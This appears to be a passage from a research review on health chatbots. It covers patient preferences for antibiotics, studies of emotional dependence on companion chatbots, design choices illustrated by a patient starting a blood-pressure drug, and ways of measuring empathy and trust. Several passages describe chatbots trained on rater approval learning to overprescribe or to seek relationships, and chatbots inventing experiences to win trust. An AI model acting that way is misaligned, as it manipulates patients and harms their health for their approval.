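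Many participants expected a medical consultation to end in a prescription. "We can take rest by ourselves," one said. Others trusted antibiotics or injections because they seemed to have worked before, or thought a chatbot that offered several options didn't sound like a real doctor. One participant called the chatbot that overprescribed "more empathetic", although the chats differed only in the treatment. A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings could teach it to prescribe antibiotics for colds and mistakenly conclude that it was becoming more empathetic.

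The researchers then showed another hundred people the customary advice alongside guideline-based advice with a short explanation. For the toddler, the explanation acknowledged that antidiarrhoeal medicine can stop diarrhoea quickly but said that doctors do not recommend it for children under two. This time 85% preferred the guideline-based advice.

The improvement is large, but the comparison favoured the explanation. It gave reasons against the treatment shown beside it, and the other chatbot could not reply. A researcher was also present throughout, so some participants may have guessed which choice she hoped for. In real life, a patient would see only one chatbot and might still buy antibiotics at a pharmacy afterwards.

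A chatbot that follows local custom on antibiotics will please more patients, but it will add to antibiotic resistance, which harms people who never used the chatbot. If it states the guidelines without comment, some patients will go elsewhere. One participant said they would need another doctor afterwards "for some real treatment".

Explaining the difference is the most promising option, although it also has drawbacks. Some participants found the extra information hard to take in or thought it made the chatbot less authoritative. Raghunath and colleagues also worry that such explanations could erode patients' trust in their local doctors, who may have prescribed antibiotics last time. Explaining how antibiotics work also does not answer every objection. One participant wanted medicine for the man with the cold because he was missing two days at the office.

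### How dependence can build

A chatbot that never gives a wrong answer can still encourage emotional dependence, meaning reliance on it for emotional support in a way that displaces other relationships or care, or that is distressing to stop. Much of what encourages dependence also makes a chatbot useful. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that companion chatbots are available at any hour, cost little or nothing, and can be used without worry about annoying them. A chatbot won't sound tired when a patient brings up the same biopsy for the third time, as a sister might.

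Validation can start a cycle of reliance. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes people who told a companion chatbot about a problem, received support, and returned with the next one, until some depended on it for advice. One participant felt sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else", so her loneliness may have begun before she used the chatbot.

Memory makes a chatbot feel more personal. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, some users had a version that remembered readings from a wearable device. About 41% of them praised its memory or use of data, compared with 14% of the other users. Some of those other users asked for a chatbot that remembered past conversations. One user liked not having to explain much about how they were feeling. That convenience may encourage people to return, but the study does not show that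 memory made anyone dependent.

### What happened over weeks of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, run by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

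On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Average scores for emotional dependence were low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. This is the study's most quoted result, but it is only a correlation. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month might well talk for longer.

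The randomised comparisons are less alarming, but their results are mixed. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence. A general assistant that people consult about every decision may therefore also encourage dependence, even if they never discuss their feelings with it.

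Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) returned to the same trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* and looked at whether participants would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, a human, both or neither.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
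| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this is good evidence that a month of personal conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI. The shift was greater in people whose chatbot had validated their feelings more often, though those people may also have shared more feelings. Most participants would still have chosen a human, and the researchers did not record whom they actually turned to afterwards.

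None of this shows whether a warmer chatbot creates more attachment than a cooler one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested that directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They altered the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that eagerly sought a relationship. They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

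At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, though, people with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, both by 6 points. They did not find the chatbot any more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking version, and the most intense one put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already close to the moderate version.

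The shrinking lead shows a weakness in training chatbots on raters' approval. Raters usually judge a single exchange, and a relationship-seeking chatbot is most appealing at first.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because their questionnaire scores for wanting the AI rose over the month while their scores for liking it fell. This classification is not a diagnosis. About one more person showed the pattern for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version of the AI rather than politics with a cold one. Giving the model a memory of past conversations had little effect on attachment, though users clearly noticed the memory.

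The relationship-seeking versions of these models joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. A medical chatbot can tell a patient that her fear makes sense without doing any of this. The trial did not test expressed empathy separately from these behaviours.

In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played word games daily for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

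### Telling dependence from useful reliance

Time spent using a chatbot is a poor measure of dependence on it. A man who has panic attacks on trains might message a chatbot every day for six weeks while he practises riding one stop, then two. The alliance has helped him if he can then take the train with a dead phone. But if he can no longer board without messaging the chatbot, he has replaced one problem with another, even if he would give it the highest rating for bond.

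Chronic illness is different because the need for help may never end. A woman with diabetes could ask a chatbot about her meals for twenty years, much as she uses a glucose meter, without being harmed by it. It would be more worrying if she stopped seeing her nurse or could not cope when the chatbot was unavailable for a day.

Benefit and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. Taking the chatbot away from them could do harm. The paper describes Replika users who felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed their companion or ended the relationship.

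*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term. The meta-analysis found no significant long-term effect, but most of the trials followed people for eight weeks at most. The benefits were larger when chatbots gave personalised and empathic replies and when interactions were longer. Developers who removed everything that might encourage attachment would probably make their chatbots less helpful. In Kirk's trial, the largest group of participants (45%) came to like the AI more as they came to want it more, as one would expect if they valued it.

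Some chatbots are also designed to help in a single session. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to a survey alone or a survey followed by one session with a chatbot that helped them see the breakup differently. A week later, among those who completed the study, distress had fallen about 0.7 standard deviations more in the chatbot group, and there were signs of a smaller advantage over the following month. Because the trial compared the chatbot only with a survey, it cannot show whether the technique helped or whether any sympathetic conversation would have done as well, but in either case the benefit did not require repeated use.

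## Design choices that support alliance and warranted trust

A 55-year-old roofer has his first prescription for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. He feels well, but he works on ladders and has read in the leaflet that up to 1 in 10 people get dizzy on it. He asks a chatbot whether he really has to take it.

Some of the advice on how a chatbot should handle this conversation comes from experiments with chatbots, and the rest comes from what good doctors and therapists do.

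### What the experiments cover

Qin, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, reviewed 31 experiments from 2008 to 2023 that varied how a health chatbot communicated. More than half concerned mental health. Between them, the experiments tried 11 kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Experiments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic responses | 18 | Acknowledging that a situation is stressful |
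| Self-disclosure | 6 | Describing the chatbot's own "experience" of exam nerves |
| Referring back | 5 | Summarising symptoms the user mentioned earlier |
| Small talk | 5 | Asking about favourite holidays |
| Social etiquette | 4 | Greeting and thanking the user |
| Explanation | 4 | Naming the symptoms that point to a diagnosis |
| Humour | 3 | Ending a session with a joke |
| Emotional expressiveness | 2 | Adding emojis |
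| Personalisation | 1 | Fitting advice to the user's current obstacles |
| Open questions | 1 | Asking why the user wants to stop smoking |
| Partnership | 1 | Asking for consent before moving on |

The meta-analysis covered 25 of the experiments, with 4,525 participants. Users rated chatbots with these behaviours 0.45 standard deviations higher than plainer versions (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). These chatbots also had better effects on users' psychological state, such as stress or mood (0.49, 0.19 to 0.78). The effects on use of the chatbot (0.11, −0.05 to 0.26) and on health (0.18, −0.13 to 0.50) were not significant.

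Only three experiments contributed to the health result. Removing one raises the estimate to 0.44, and removing another lowers it to zero. The "health" outcomes in this literature are mostly measures such as the intention to get vaccinated or to cook a recommended recipe.

The evidence for the psychological benefit is also weaker than it looks. Eleven of the 25 experiments had a high risk of bias, and the effect shrank by 0.26 with each later year of publication. Qin and colleagues call this decline slight, but at that rate the average benefit would disappear within two years, though the experiments span too few years to support such a forecast.

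Open questions and partnership are the behaviours closest to a therapeutic alliance. One experiment tested both, in a chatbot for smokers, and found no significant effect on alliance or on motivation to quit. None of the 11 behaviours involves checking understanding, disagreeing, repairing a mistake or handing over to a person. The evidence for each step of the roofer's conversation is therefore uneven:

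| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Say what the system is and cannot do | Tested with chatbot replies, with mixed results |
| Ask what the patient wants | Tested with chatbots, and users preferred it |
| Agree on a goal and next task | Tested with chatbots as part of a longer routine |
| Give information in small parts | Tested with chatbots alongside other changes |
| Check understanding | Inferred from human care |
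| Express uncertainty in usable terms | Tested mainly on written descriptions of medicines |
| Disagree without dismissing | Explanations tested with chatbot replies, the rest inferred |
| Repair a misunderstanding | Inferred from psychotherapy |
| Hand over to a person | Tried in chatbot programmes, with few comparisons |
| Close without inviting needless return | Inferred from research on dependence |

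### Opening the conversation

The chatbot starts by telling the roofer that it is an AI program, that it can explain the leaflet, and that it cannot see his medical record or change his prescription. Some laws require such a notice, and patients who learn late that they have been talking to an AI can feel let down. *Generative AI as Third Agent* mentions a patient who was disappointed to discover that she had been corresponding with a chatbot. A November 2026 commentary, *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, argues that health systems should have a written policy on disclosure and study how it changes trust over time.

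A general disclaimer is a poor substitute for saying what the chatbot cannot do. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain, rashes and fever in a child. For the seven answers with a disclaimer, between 50% and 89% of participants would seek a second opinion, depending on the answer. For the eight without one, the paper gives a range of 41% to 89%, but its figures for neutral and negative responses imply a minimum of 63%. Disclaimers had no clear advantage with either range, and the survey cannot isolate their effect because the answers also differed in topic and accuracy.

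Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that fit the symptom and tell the patient what to do. For the roofer, that means saying that swelling of the lips or tongue while taking this drug is an emergency and that he should call an ambulance, which a general disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" leaves out.

The chatbot then asks what he most wants to sort out. He might want permission not to take the tablets, or he might want to know how likely he is to fall. He says he wants his blood pressure down but can't risk getting dizzy on a roof.

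Users seem to welcome clarifying questions from a chatbot. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version trained to ask for context. In a blinded study, 130 US adults discussed a health question of their own with both versions, in random order, and rated the questioning version as more helpful, relevant and tailored to them. In earlier interviews, people valued the questions even when they had to wait several messages for an answer. The questioning version also displayed its best answer so far in a separate column, which may have made the wait easier.

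### From a goal to a task

The roofer and the chatbot agree on a task for the morning. Before his first dose, he will ring the pharmacist and ask how to avoid getting dizzy at work.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a Google trial, tested a chatbot routine that included this kind of planning. The chatbot had patients choose their goals, asked about their health, explained what to expect at the appointment, and drew up questions and a summary for the clinician. The control group used the same model with minimal instructions. The analysis covers 802 US adults and 866 conversations.

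Afterwards, 74% of patients who used the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57% of the control group, and 81% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67%. Doctors who did not know the study's design judged 67% of the structured sessions comprehensive and 51% of the others. However, patients answered the survey after only about half of the conversations, and only 79 of those were in the control group. Patients' and doctors' ratings were not significantly correlated, so feeling prepared is not a reliable sign of thorough preparation.

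Trials that followed patients for longer are less encouraging. *Nudge Pragmatic Trial Finds No Improvement in Adherence to Cardiovascular Medications* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned 9,501 patients who were late refilling their heart or blood-pressure drugs to usual care or to one of three kinds of text message. One kind included a preprogrammed chatbot that asked patients what was keeping them from refilling. A year later, the groups did not differ significantly in how many days' medication they had. Under the trial's protocol, *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence*, the chatbot contacted patients only on days 5 and 9, and only if they still had not refilled, so two short chats were a weak test of whether agreeing on a plan helps.

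More coaching does not guarantee better results, though. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes a trial by Persell and colleagues with 333 adults whose blood pressure was too high. An AI coaching app made them more confident that they could control it. But after six months their systolic pressure was only 2.0 mmHg lower than in a group with a simpler tracking app, and the confidence interval (4.9 lower to 0.8 higher) included zero.

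Ansari, Abu Saifan and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management*, reviewed nine studies and found mixed effects on blood pressure and medication adherence. They conclude that chatbots improve home monitoring more consistently, but the evidence for this is weak. In the only randomised trial for which they give monitoring figures, chatbot users recorded fewer readings (12.0 out of 14) than people using paper (13.4).

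### Short messages and the multi-agent chatbot

The roofer asked about dizziness, so the chatbot explains only that side effect. It discusses others only if he asks or if one of them matters to his plan.

The best-controlled comparison of ways to structure such exchanges is a therapy study, *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three chatbots for eight days. All three used GPT-4o. Two taught the Self-Attachment Technique, in which people learn to comfort themselves by imagining that they are caring for their childhood selves.

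The multi-agent version divided the conversation into 12 stages, such as identifying an emotion, exploring its cause and suggesting an exercise. Separate agents, each with its own instructions, handled the stages and shared a memory of what the user had said. A separate model call checked whether the user had said enough to move on. The single-agent version had the same instructions and exercises in one long prompt, and the unguided version had no therapy instructions.

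| | Multi-agent | Single agent | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages per person | 20.9 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| Average length in characters | 230 | 409 | 635 |
| Naturalness, out of 5 | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Empathy, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |

Only the difference in naturalness was statistically significant. The unguided chatbot, which had no information about the therapy, scored highest for empathy. The researchers measured trust and empathy with one question each and used no alliance questionnaire, so the trial provides little evidence about alliance or trust.

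Elahimanesh and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's architecture matters as much as its instructions. Their trial cannot establish this, because the multi-agent version also had long-term memory and chose exercises to suit the user's mood. That version may have felt natural in large part because its messages were short, and a developer could probably get a single agent to write short messages by instructing it to.

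Short messages also make it easier to check understanding. Clinicians do this with teach-back, asking patients to explain the plan in their own words. The chatbot might ask, "Just so I know I've explained this properly, what would you do if you felt dizzy?" If the roofer says he would stop the tablets and tell nobody, the chatbot needs to explain the plan again.

### Putting odds into words

The wording of a side-effect warning can affect how much it frightens people. Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, had 244 people read about four invented medicines. For three of the four, people expected more side effects when they read how many patients get them than when they read how many do not. They also expected more when the odds appeared as "1 in 100" rather than "1%", although earlier research suggests that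 people understand the "1 in 100" form more easily.

Expecting a side effect can sometimes bring it on, which researchers call the nocebo effect. Kube and colleagues tested this by putting an inert cream on people's arms and telling them it might itch. Only 11% of 179 participants reported itching, and the wording of the odds made no significant difference. In a further experiment with higher stated odds, 17% reported itching, but people who received no warning about it did so just as much. The warnings did not produce a nocebo effect, so the experiments could not show whether better wording prevents one. Earlier work summarised in *Nocebo Effects and Their Influence on Clinical Trials and Practice* suggested that positive wording reduces both anxiety and side effects.

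The roofer needs to know that the drug could make him dizzy before he climbs a ladder, so telling him only that most people are fine is not enough. A reasonable compromise is to tell him both how many people get dizzy and how many don't: "Up to 10 in every 100 people get dizzy on this drug, and at least 90 don't. Nobody can tell in advance which you'll be." Kube's experiments did not test this combined wording.

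Vague words are a poor way to express doubt. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rated how confident each answer sounded on a seven-point scale. Accurate answers averaged 5.4 when worded confidently and 5.3 when worded tentatively, while inaccurate answers averaged 4.0 and 4.1, respectively. Apparently, participants thought answers sounded less confident when they believed them to be wrong and hardly noticed the hedging.

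They were also better at spotting wrong advice than the participants in Shekar's experiment. Between 11% and 36% of them thought a given wrong answer was accurate, while 62% to 87% thought a given right answer was. But some of the wrong answers were crude, such as a claim that heartburn is never dangerous, and no clinician had checked which answers were right.

### Disagreement and mistakes

The roofer now says he will skip the tablets on days he works at height. If the chatbot agrees, he may go untreated for most of the week, but if it simply tells him to follow his doctor's instructions, he may close the app and skip the tablets anyway.

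The chatbot can disagree with the plan and still take his reason seriously. It can tell him that avoiding a fall is a good reason to be careful, that skipping doses would leave his blood pressure uncontrolled on those days, and that the pharmacist may know a safer way, such as taking the first dose at bedtime. Raghunath's experiment in Bangalore supports explaining the advice, since far more people preferred guideline-based advice when it came with an explanation. *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of companion-like behaviour in chatbots, offers some evidence against dismissing people's concerns, since US participants liked and trusted a chatbot less when it invalidated the user. Neither study followed a patient through an actual disagreement.

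Later the chatbot writes as if the patient had already started the drug, and he replies, "I told you, I haven't taken any yet." The chatbot should say what it got wrong, withdraw any advice that depended on the mistake, and check that it now has the facts right, because an apology alone would leave the bad advice uncorrected.

Designing a chatbot to recover from its mistakes borrows from the way therapists repair ruptures in the alliance. People interviewed for *The Typing Cure* (2024), a study of chatbots for mental health support, were sometimes frustrated when a chatbot made wrong assumptions or lost track of what they had said. But some misunderstandings prompted them to explain themselves more fully, so a mistake need not end a useful conversation. A trial could test repair by having a chatbot deliberately make a harmless mistake and varying how it responds when the user objects.

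### Handing over and ending

The roofer mentions that he takes ibuprofen for his back most days. Taken with lisinopril, ibuprofen can harm the kidneys and make lisinopril less effective, so a pharmacist or doctor needs to decide what he should do. The chatbot adds this to a short summary for the morning call: lisinopril not yet started, works on ladders, worried about dizziness, takes ibuprofen most days. He corrects any mistakes and can then read the summary out on the phone instead of relying on memory.

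Patients already use LLMs to prepare questions for their clinicians. In the diary study *More than Decision Support* (2026), a patient with gum disease used an LLM's suggestions to prepare three questions for her dentist, about crown materials, chewing after surgery and discoloration. The effect of such preparation on the consultation is less clear. Tan and colleagues sent a survey two weeks later but received responses for only 95 conversations.

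Handover can also be automatic. Ansari and colleagues describe a University of Pennsylvania programme in which a chatbot and clinicians jointly handled patients' text messages about blood pressure. The chatbot made one safety-related sorting error in 1,393 messages, and no patient was harmed. The patients were health system employees in a supervised programme, so a chatbot open to the public could do worse.

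To close, the chatbot repeats the plan in a sentence and tells him which symptoms need urgent help. It does not ask another question to keep him talking or suggest that he come back tomorrow to say how he feels. A reminder to record his blood pressure in two weeks would be appropriate because it serves his treatment.

If the roofer rings the pharmacist and starts his tablets, the conversation has succeeded, even if he never opens the app again. Qin's meta-analysis, however, treats greater use of a chatbot as a good outcome.

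### Human names and talk of feelings

Some designers would give the chatbot a name and have it speak like a person. Users of a menstrual health chatbot in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) perceived it as feminine, and for some this made it a safe place to ask sensitive questions. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, which is about a chatbot that teaches women about heart attacks, notes that people tend to trust and engage more when they think they are talking to a human.

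*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of chatbots with adjustable personalities, concludes that human-like features increase engagement but also foster misplaced trust. A chatbot can also benefit from being openly a machine. Research summarised in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* suggests that people worry less about judgement and disclose more when they believe they are talking to a computer. Other research suggests that distrust of AI may cancel out this benefit when the stakes are high, as they are in medicine.

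*A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) recommends a human-like tone where appropriate and clear boundaries to prevent excessive attachment. The researchers drew the checklist from 43 earlier papers and tried it on Woebot, but have not tested whether following it helps users.

A chatbot's name probably matters less than what it claims about itself. Calling a chatbot Anna misleads nobody if it has said it is a program. But if it tells the roofer that it was nervous about its first tablets too, it is inventing an experience to win his trust. Qin's review counts this kind of self-disclosure as a communication skill.

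Claims of closeness may also be ineffective. In *CompanionSim*, participants liked and trusted a chatbot less when it claimed to have a relationship with the user. They also liked it less, and trusted its competence less, when it referred to being an AI. This supports stating clearly, once, that the chatbot is an AI instead of repeating it in every message. It doesn't justify hiding the fact, because some loss of trust may be warranted.

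### Memory across sessions

If the roofer returns in a month, a chatbot with memory will still have the details about the ladders and the ibuprofen. If the chatbot has no memory, he has to explain everything again and might leave out the ibuprofen. *The Typing Cure* reports that losing context in this way frustrated people.

Memory can also cause problems. If the chatbot hasn't updated its record to show that he started lisinopril, it could overlook the drug as a likely cause of a new cough. Stored conversations are also a privacy risk, and he may not want the chatbot to bring up a remark he made on a bad night. The concern that memory encourages attachment has less support, since memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk's trial. There is also no good evidence that memory builds trust. In Elahimanesh's study, only the multi-agent chatbot had memory, but users' ratings of how well the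 chatbots remembered past conversations did not differ significantly.

For a medical chatbot's memory, a short list of facts that patients can see, correct and delete seems better than a hidden record of everything they have said. The chatbot should also confirm important facts before relying on them. Both suggestions are inferences from how clinicians keep medication lists. A trial could easily compare the two kinds of memory.

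### Who sets the tone

A chatbot can adapt its tone to each user automatically or let users choose it. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested automatic adaptation with 162 US adults, who each chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, the chatbot adjusted its style to match theirs after every message. These participants were 0.35 standard deviations less satisfied than the others, and their ratings of how much the chatbot adapted to them were 0.48 standard deviations lower. Brandt and Wang suggest that the shifting style made the chatbot seem incoherent.

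Participants who also designed a picture to represent the chatbot felt more rapport with it. Brandt and Wang therefore favour visible choices by the user over hidden adjustments by the system. But designing a picture is different from choosing a tone, and nobody in the study was ill or frightened. A skilled doctor also adapts to each patient, usually without asking how formal to be. One method of copying people's style failed in the experiment, but a chatbot might still be able to do it well.

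If patients can choose how a chatbot talks to them, the roofer could ask for one that is always encouraging, and it might then encourage his plan to skip doses. He could safely control how formal, brief or chatty it is, as long as those settings cannot remove a warning or change the medical advice. Elahimanesh's multi-agent chatbot asked users at the start whether they preferred formal or informal language. Asking takes one message, and the preference is easy to change later.

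## How these qualities are measured

A developer can evaluate how well a chatbot handled the roofer's conversation by asking the roofer, or by having a trained rater or another language model score the transcript. The developer can also test the chatbot in conversations with hundreds of roofers played by a language model.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
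| Patient questionnaire | The patient's impression of the conversation | Ratings, added up or averaged | One good impression raises every answer, and patients cannot rate what they do not know |
| Trained raters | A transcript and written criteria | A score for each criterion | Raters are slow, and disagree about anything the words do not show |
| Automated judge | The same, given to a language model | Thousands of scores within hours | The judge rewards whatever the criteria count |
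| Simulated patients | A written character for a model to play | Long transcripts and the character's stated reactions | Real patients behave differently |

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives about the same result when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when a second person does the rating or a question is reworded. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Counting the words in a reply is reliable, but it would be a poor measure of empathy.

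Researchers often check a questionnaire's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely people's answers to its items correlate. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 is a common minimum. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* shows how much one bad item can lower alpha. The researchers gave outpatients six items from the Wake Forest Physician Trust Scale, and alpha was only 0.627. One item said that the doctor did not listen carefully, so they reversed its scoring to count disagreement as trust. Even then, patients who showed more trust on the other items showed less on this one. Perhaps many of them missed the "not". Alpha rose to 0.900 when the researchers dropped the item.

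A questionnaire can have a high alpha and still not be valid. The hardest test of a medical chatbot's score is whether it predicts how well patients later understand the advice, follow it and recover. Several plausible measures have failed tests of this kind. In Birkhäuer's review, trust in clinicians had no relationship with objective measures of health, and in Bean's experiment, people using models that did well on exam questions often ended up with the wrong answer. The benchmarks and simulations described below have not been tested this way, because they score transcripts and do not track any patients.

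### Asking the patient

The multiple sclerosis study used the CARE measure of empathy, in which patients rate a clinician on ten items, each from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). *Determinants of patient enablement at primary health care centres in central Ethiopia* lists all ten items, which include making patients feel at ease, letting them tell their story, fully understanding their concerns, explaining things and involving them in decisions.

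The measure is very reliable. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* reports an alpha of 0.93 from the developers' 2004 validation, and the Ethiopian study found 0.96. The developers suggest that the first six items mainly concern the emotional side of empathy and the rest its cognitive and behavioural sides. But *Perceived Relational Empathy and Resilience in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that a single underlying factor explained 75% of the variation in answers to the Italian version. Patients seem to form one overall impression and answer most items from it. A patient who likes a chatbot may therefore give its explanations a 5 without having understood them. The breezy reply to the woman with the mammogram might also score very well on the item about the clinician's positive outlook.

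A questionnaire that works for one kind of carer needs testing again for another. Primary care doctors already used the CARE measure widely when Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses*, tested it separately with 17 nurses at nine Scottish practices. A chatbot differs from a doctor much more than a nurse does. For instance, patients may choose "does not apply" when asked how much interest the chatbot took in them as a person. In the Chinese study, the data file stored that answer as zero, so the researchers would have counted it as worse than "poor" if they had not noticed.

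Trust scales raise the same difficulty. Researchers can replace "the doctor" with "the chatbot", much as others have done with the Working Alliance Inventory, but patients may then interpret the questions differently. For example, a patient who agrees that a chatbot listened carefully may mean only that its reply mentioned what she had typed.

Some scales are written specifically for AI. *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* (Briones-Llamoctanta, Garnique Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) mentions one for generative AI that covers benevolence, competence and reciprocity. The researchers' own scale has 24 items, six each on whether the AI seems authentic, whether it validates the user's feelings, whether it recognises emotions, and whether the user feels a bond with it. They tested it on 605 Peruvian university students, 13% of whom mainly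 used AI for emotional support.

Alpha for the whole scale was 0.975, high enough that many of the items may measure nearly the same thing. Scores for recognising emotions and for the bond correlated at 0.90. The researchers also calculated an index of overlap between each pair of dimensions. They wrote that every pair stayed below their limit of 0.95, but their table lists 0.951 for recognising emotions and the bond. They have not yet compared the scale with other trust scales, how people use AI or users' wellbeing.

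It is also unclear what a good score would be. Briones-Llamoctanta and colleagues suggest that universities could use the scale to see which design features strengthen users' emotional connection with AI, but add that high scores may call for safeguards against over-reliance. Researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire of this kind whether trust is warranted. To find out, they would have to compare how often patients accept correct advice with how often they accept incorrect advice.

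### Trained raters with written criteria

Raters can judge things that patients overlook, such as whether a chatbot asked about suicide. Researchers check raters' reliability mainly by measuring how well they agree with each other, often using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three communication experts rate 200 text conversations in which someone shared a personal problem and someone else offered support. The experts answered 21 questions taken from four existing or new sets of criteria. Their median kappa was 0.58, but it depended heavily on the question:

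| What the question asked about the supporter | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|
| How much practical advice they gave | 0.77 |
| Whether they tried to explore the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| How far they asked questions and encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 |
| How far they paraphrased to show understanding | 0.43 |
| Whether they communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings | 0.29 |

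The experts agreed on visible features of the text, such as questions or advice. They agreed much less on whether the supporter had understood, which is central to emotional appropriateness. A developer can get reliable scores by asking raters only about visible behaviour, but will miss cases where a chatbot asks the right questions and misreads the answers.

Untrained raters are a poor substitute for experts. Kumar and colleagues also used online crowdworkers, who agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. Many of the studies comparing chatbots with doctors relied on students or members of the public, so some of the variation in their results may come from the raters.

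The same study tested LLMs as judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts, slightly higher than the experts had with one another. This comparison favors the model a little, because the researchers compared it with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than one person's, but compared each expert with another individual. The model also tended to do badly on the questions that divided the experts, so using it as a judge does not make up for a vague criterion.

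### HealthBench and other automated judges

The best-known medical test with an automated judge is OpenAI's HealthBench. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations and that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a language model uses them to score each reply. For the roofer's question, a reply might gain points for saying that swollen lips are an emergency and lose points for telling him to skip doses.

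Each criterion belongs to one or more of five areas, which *TheraAgent* (2026) lists as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, instruction following and communication quality. Communication quality includes empathy, clarity and coherence. A model could therefore raise its total score substantially without showing more empathy.

To check GPT-4.1 as a judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians on whether replies met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on macro F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.5. It agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians' agreement with each other.

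Physicians often disagree with each other, so matching their marks is a modest achievement. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench adapted for Japan, two physicians marked the same 78 cases, and their scores for a case differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. The project also tried English-language judges on 52 of the original cases. They agreed with the physicians slightly less (0.67) than the physicians agreed with each other (0.73). So a difference of a few points between two chatbots on a handful of conversations means very little, though averaging over thousands of replies removes much of the noise.

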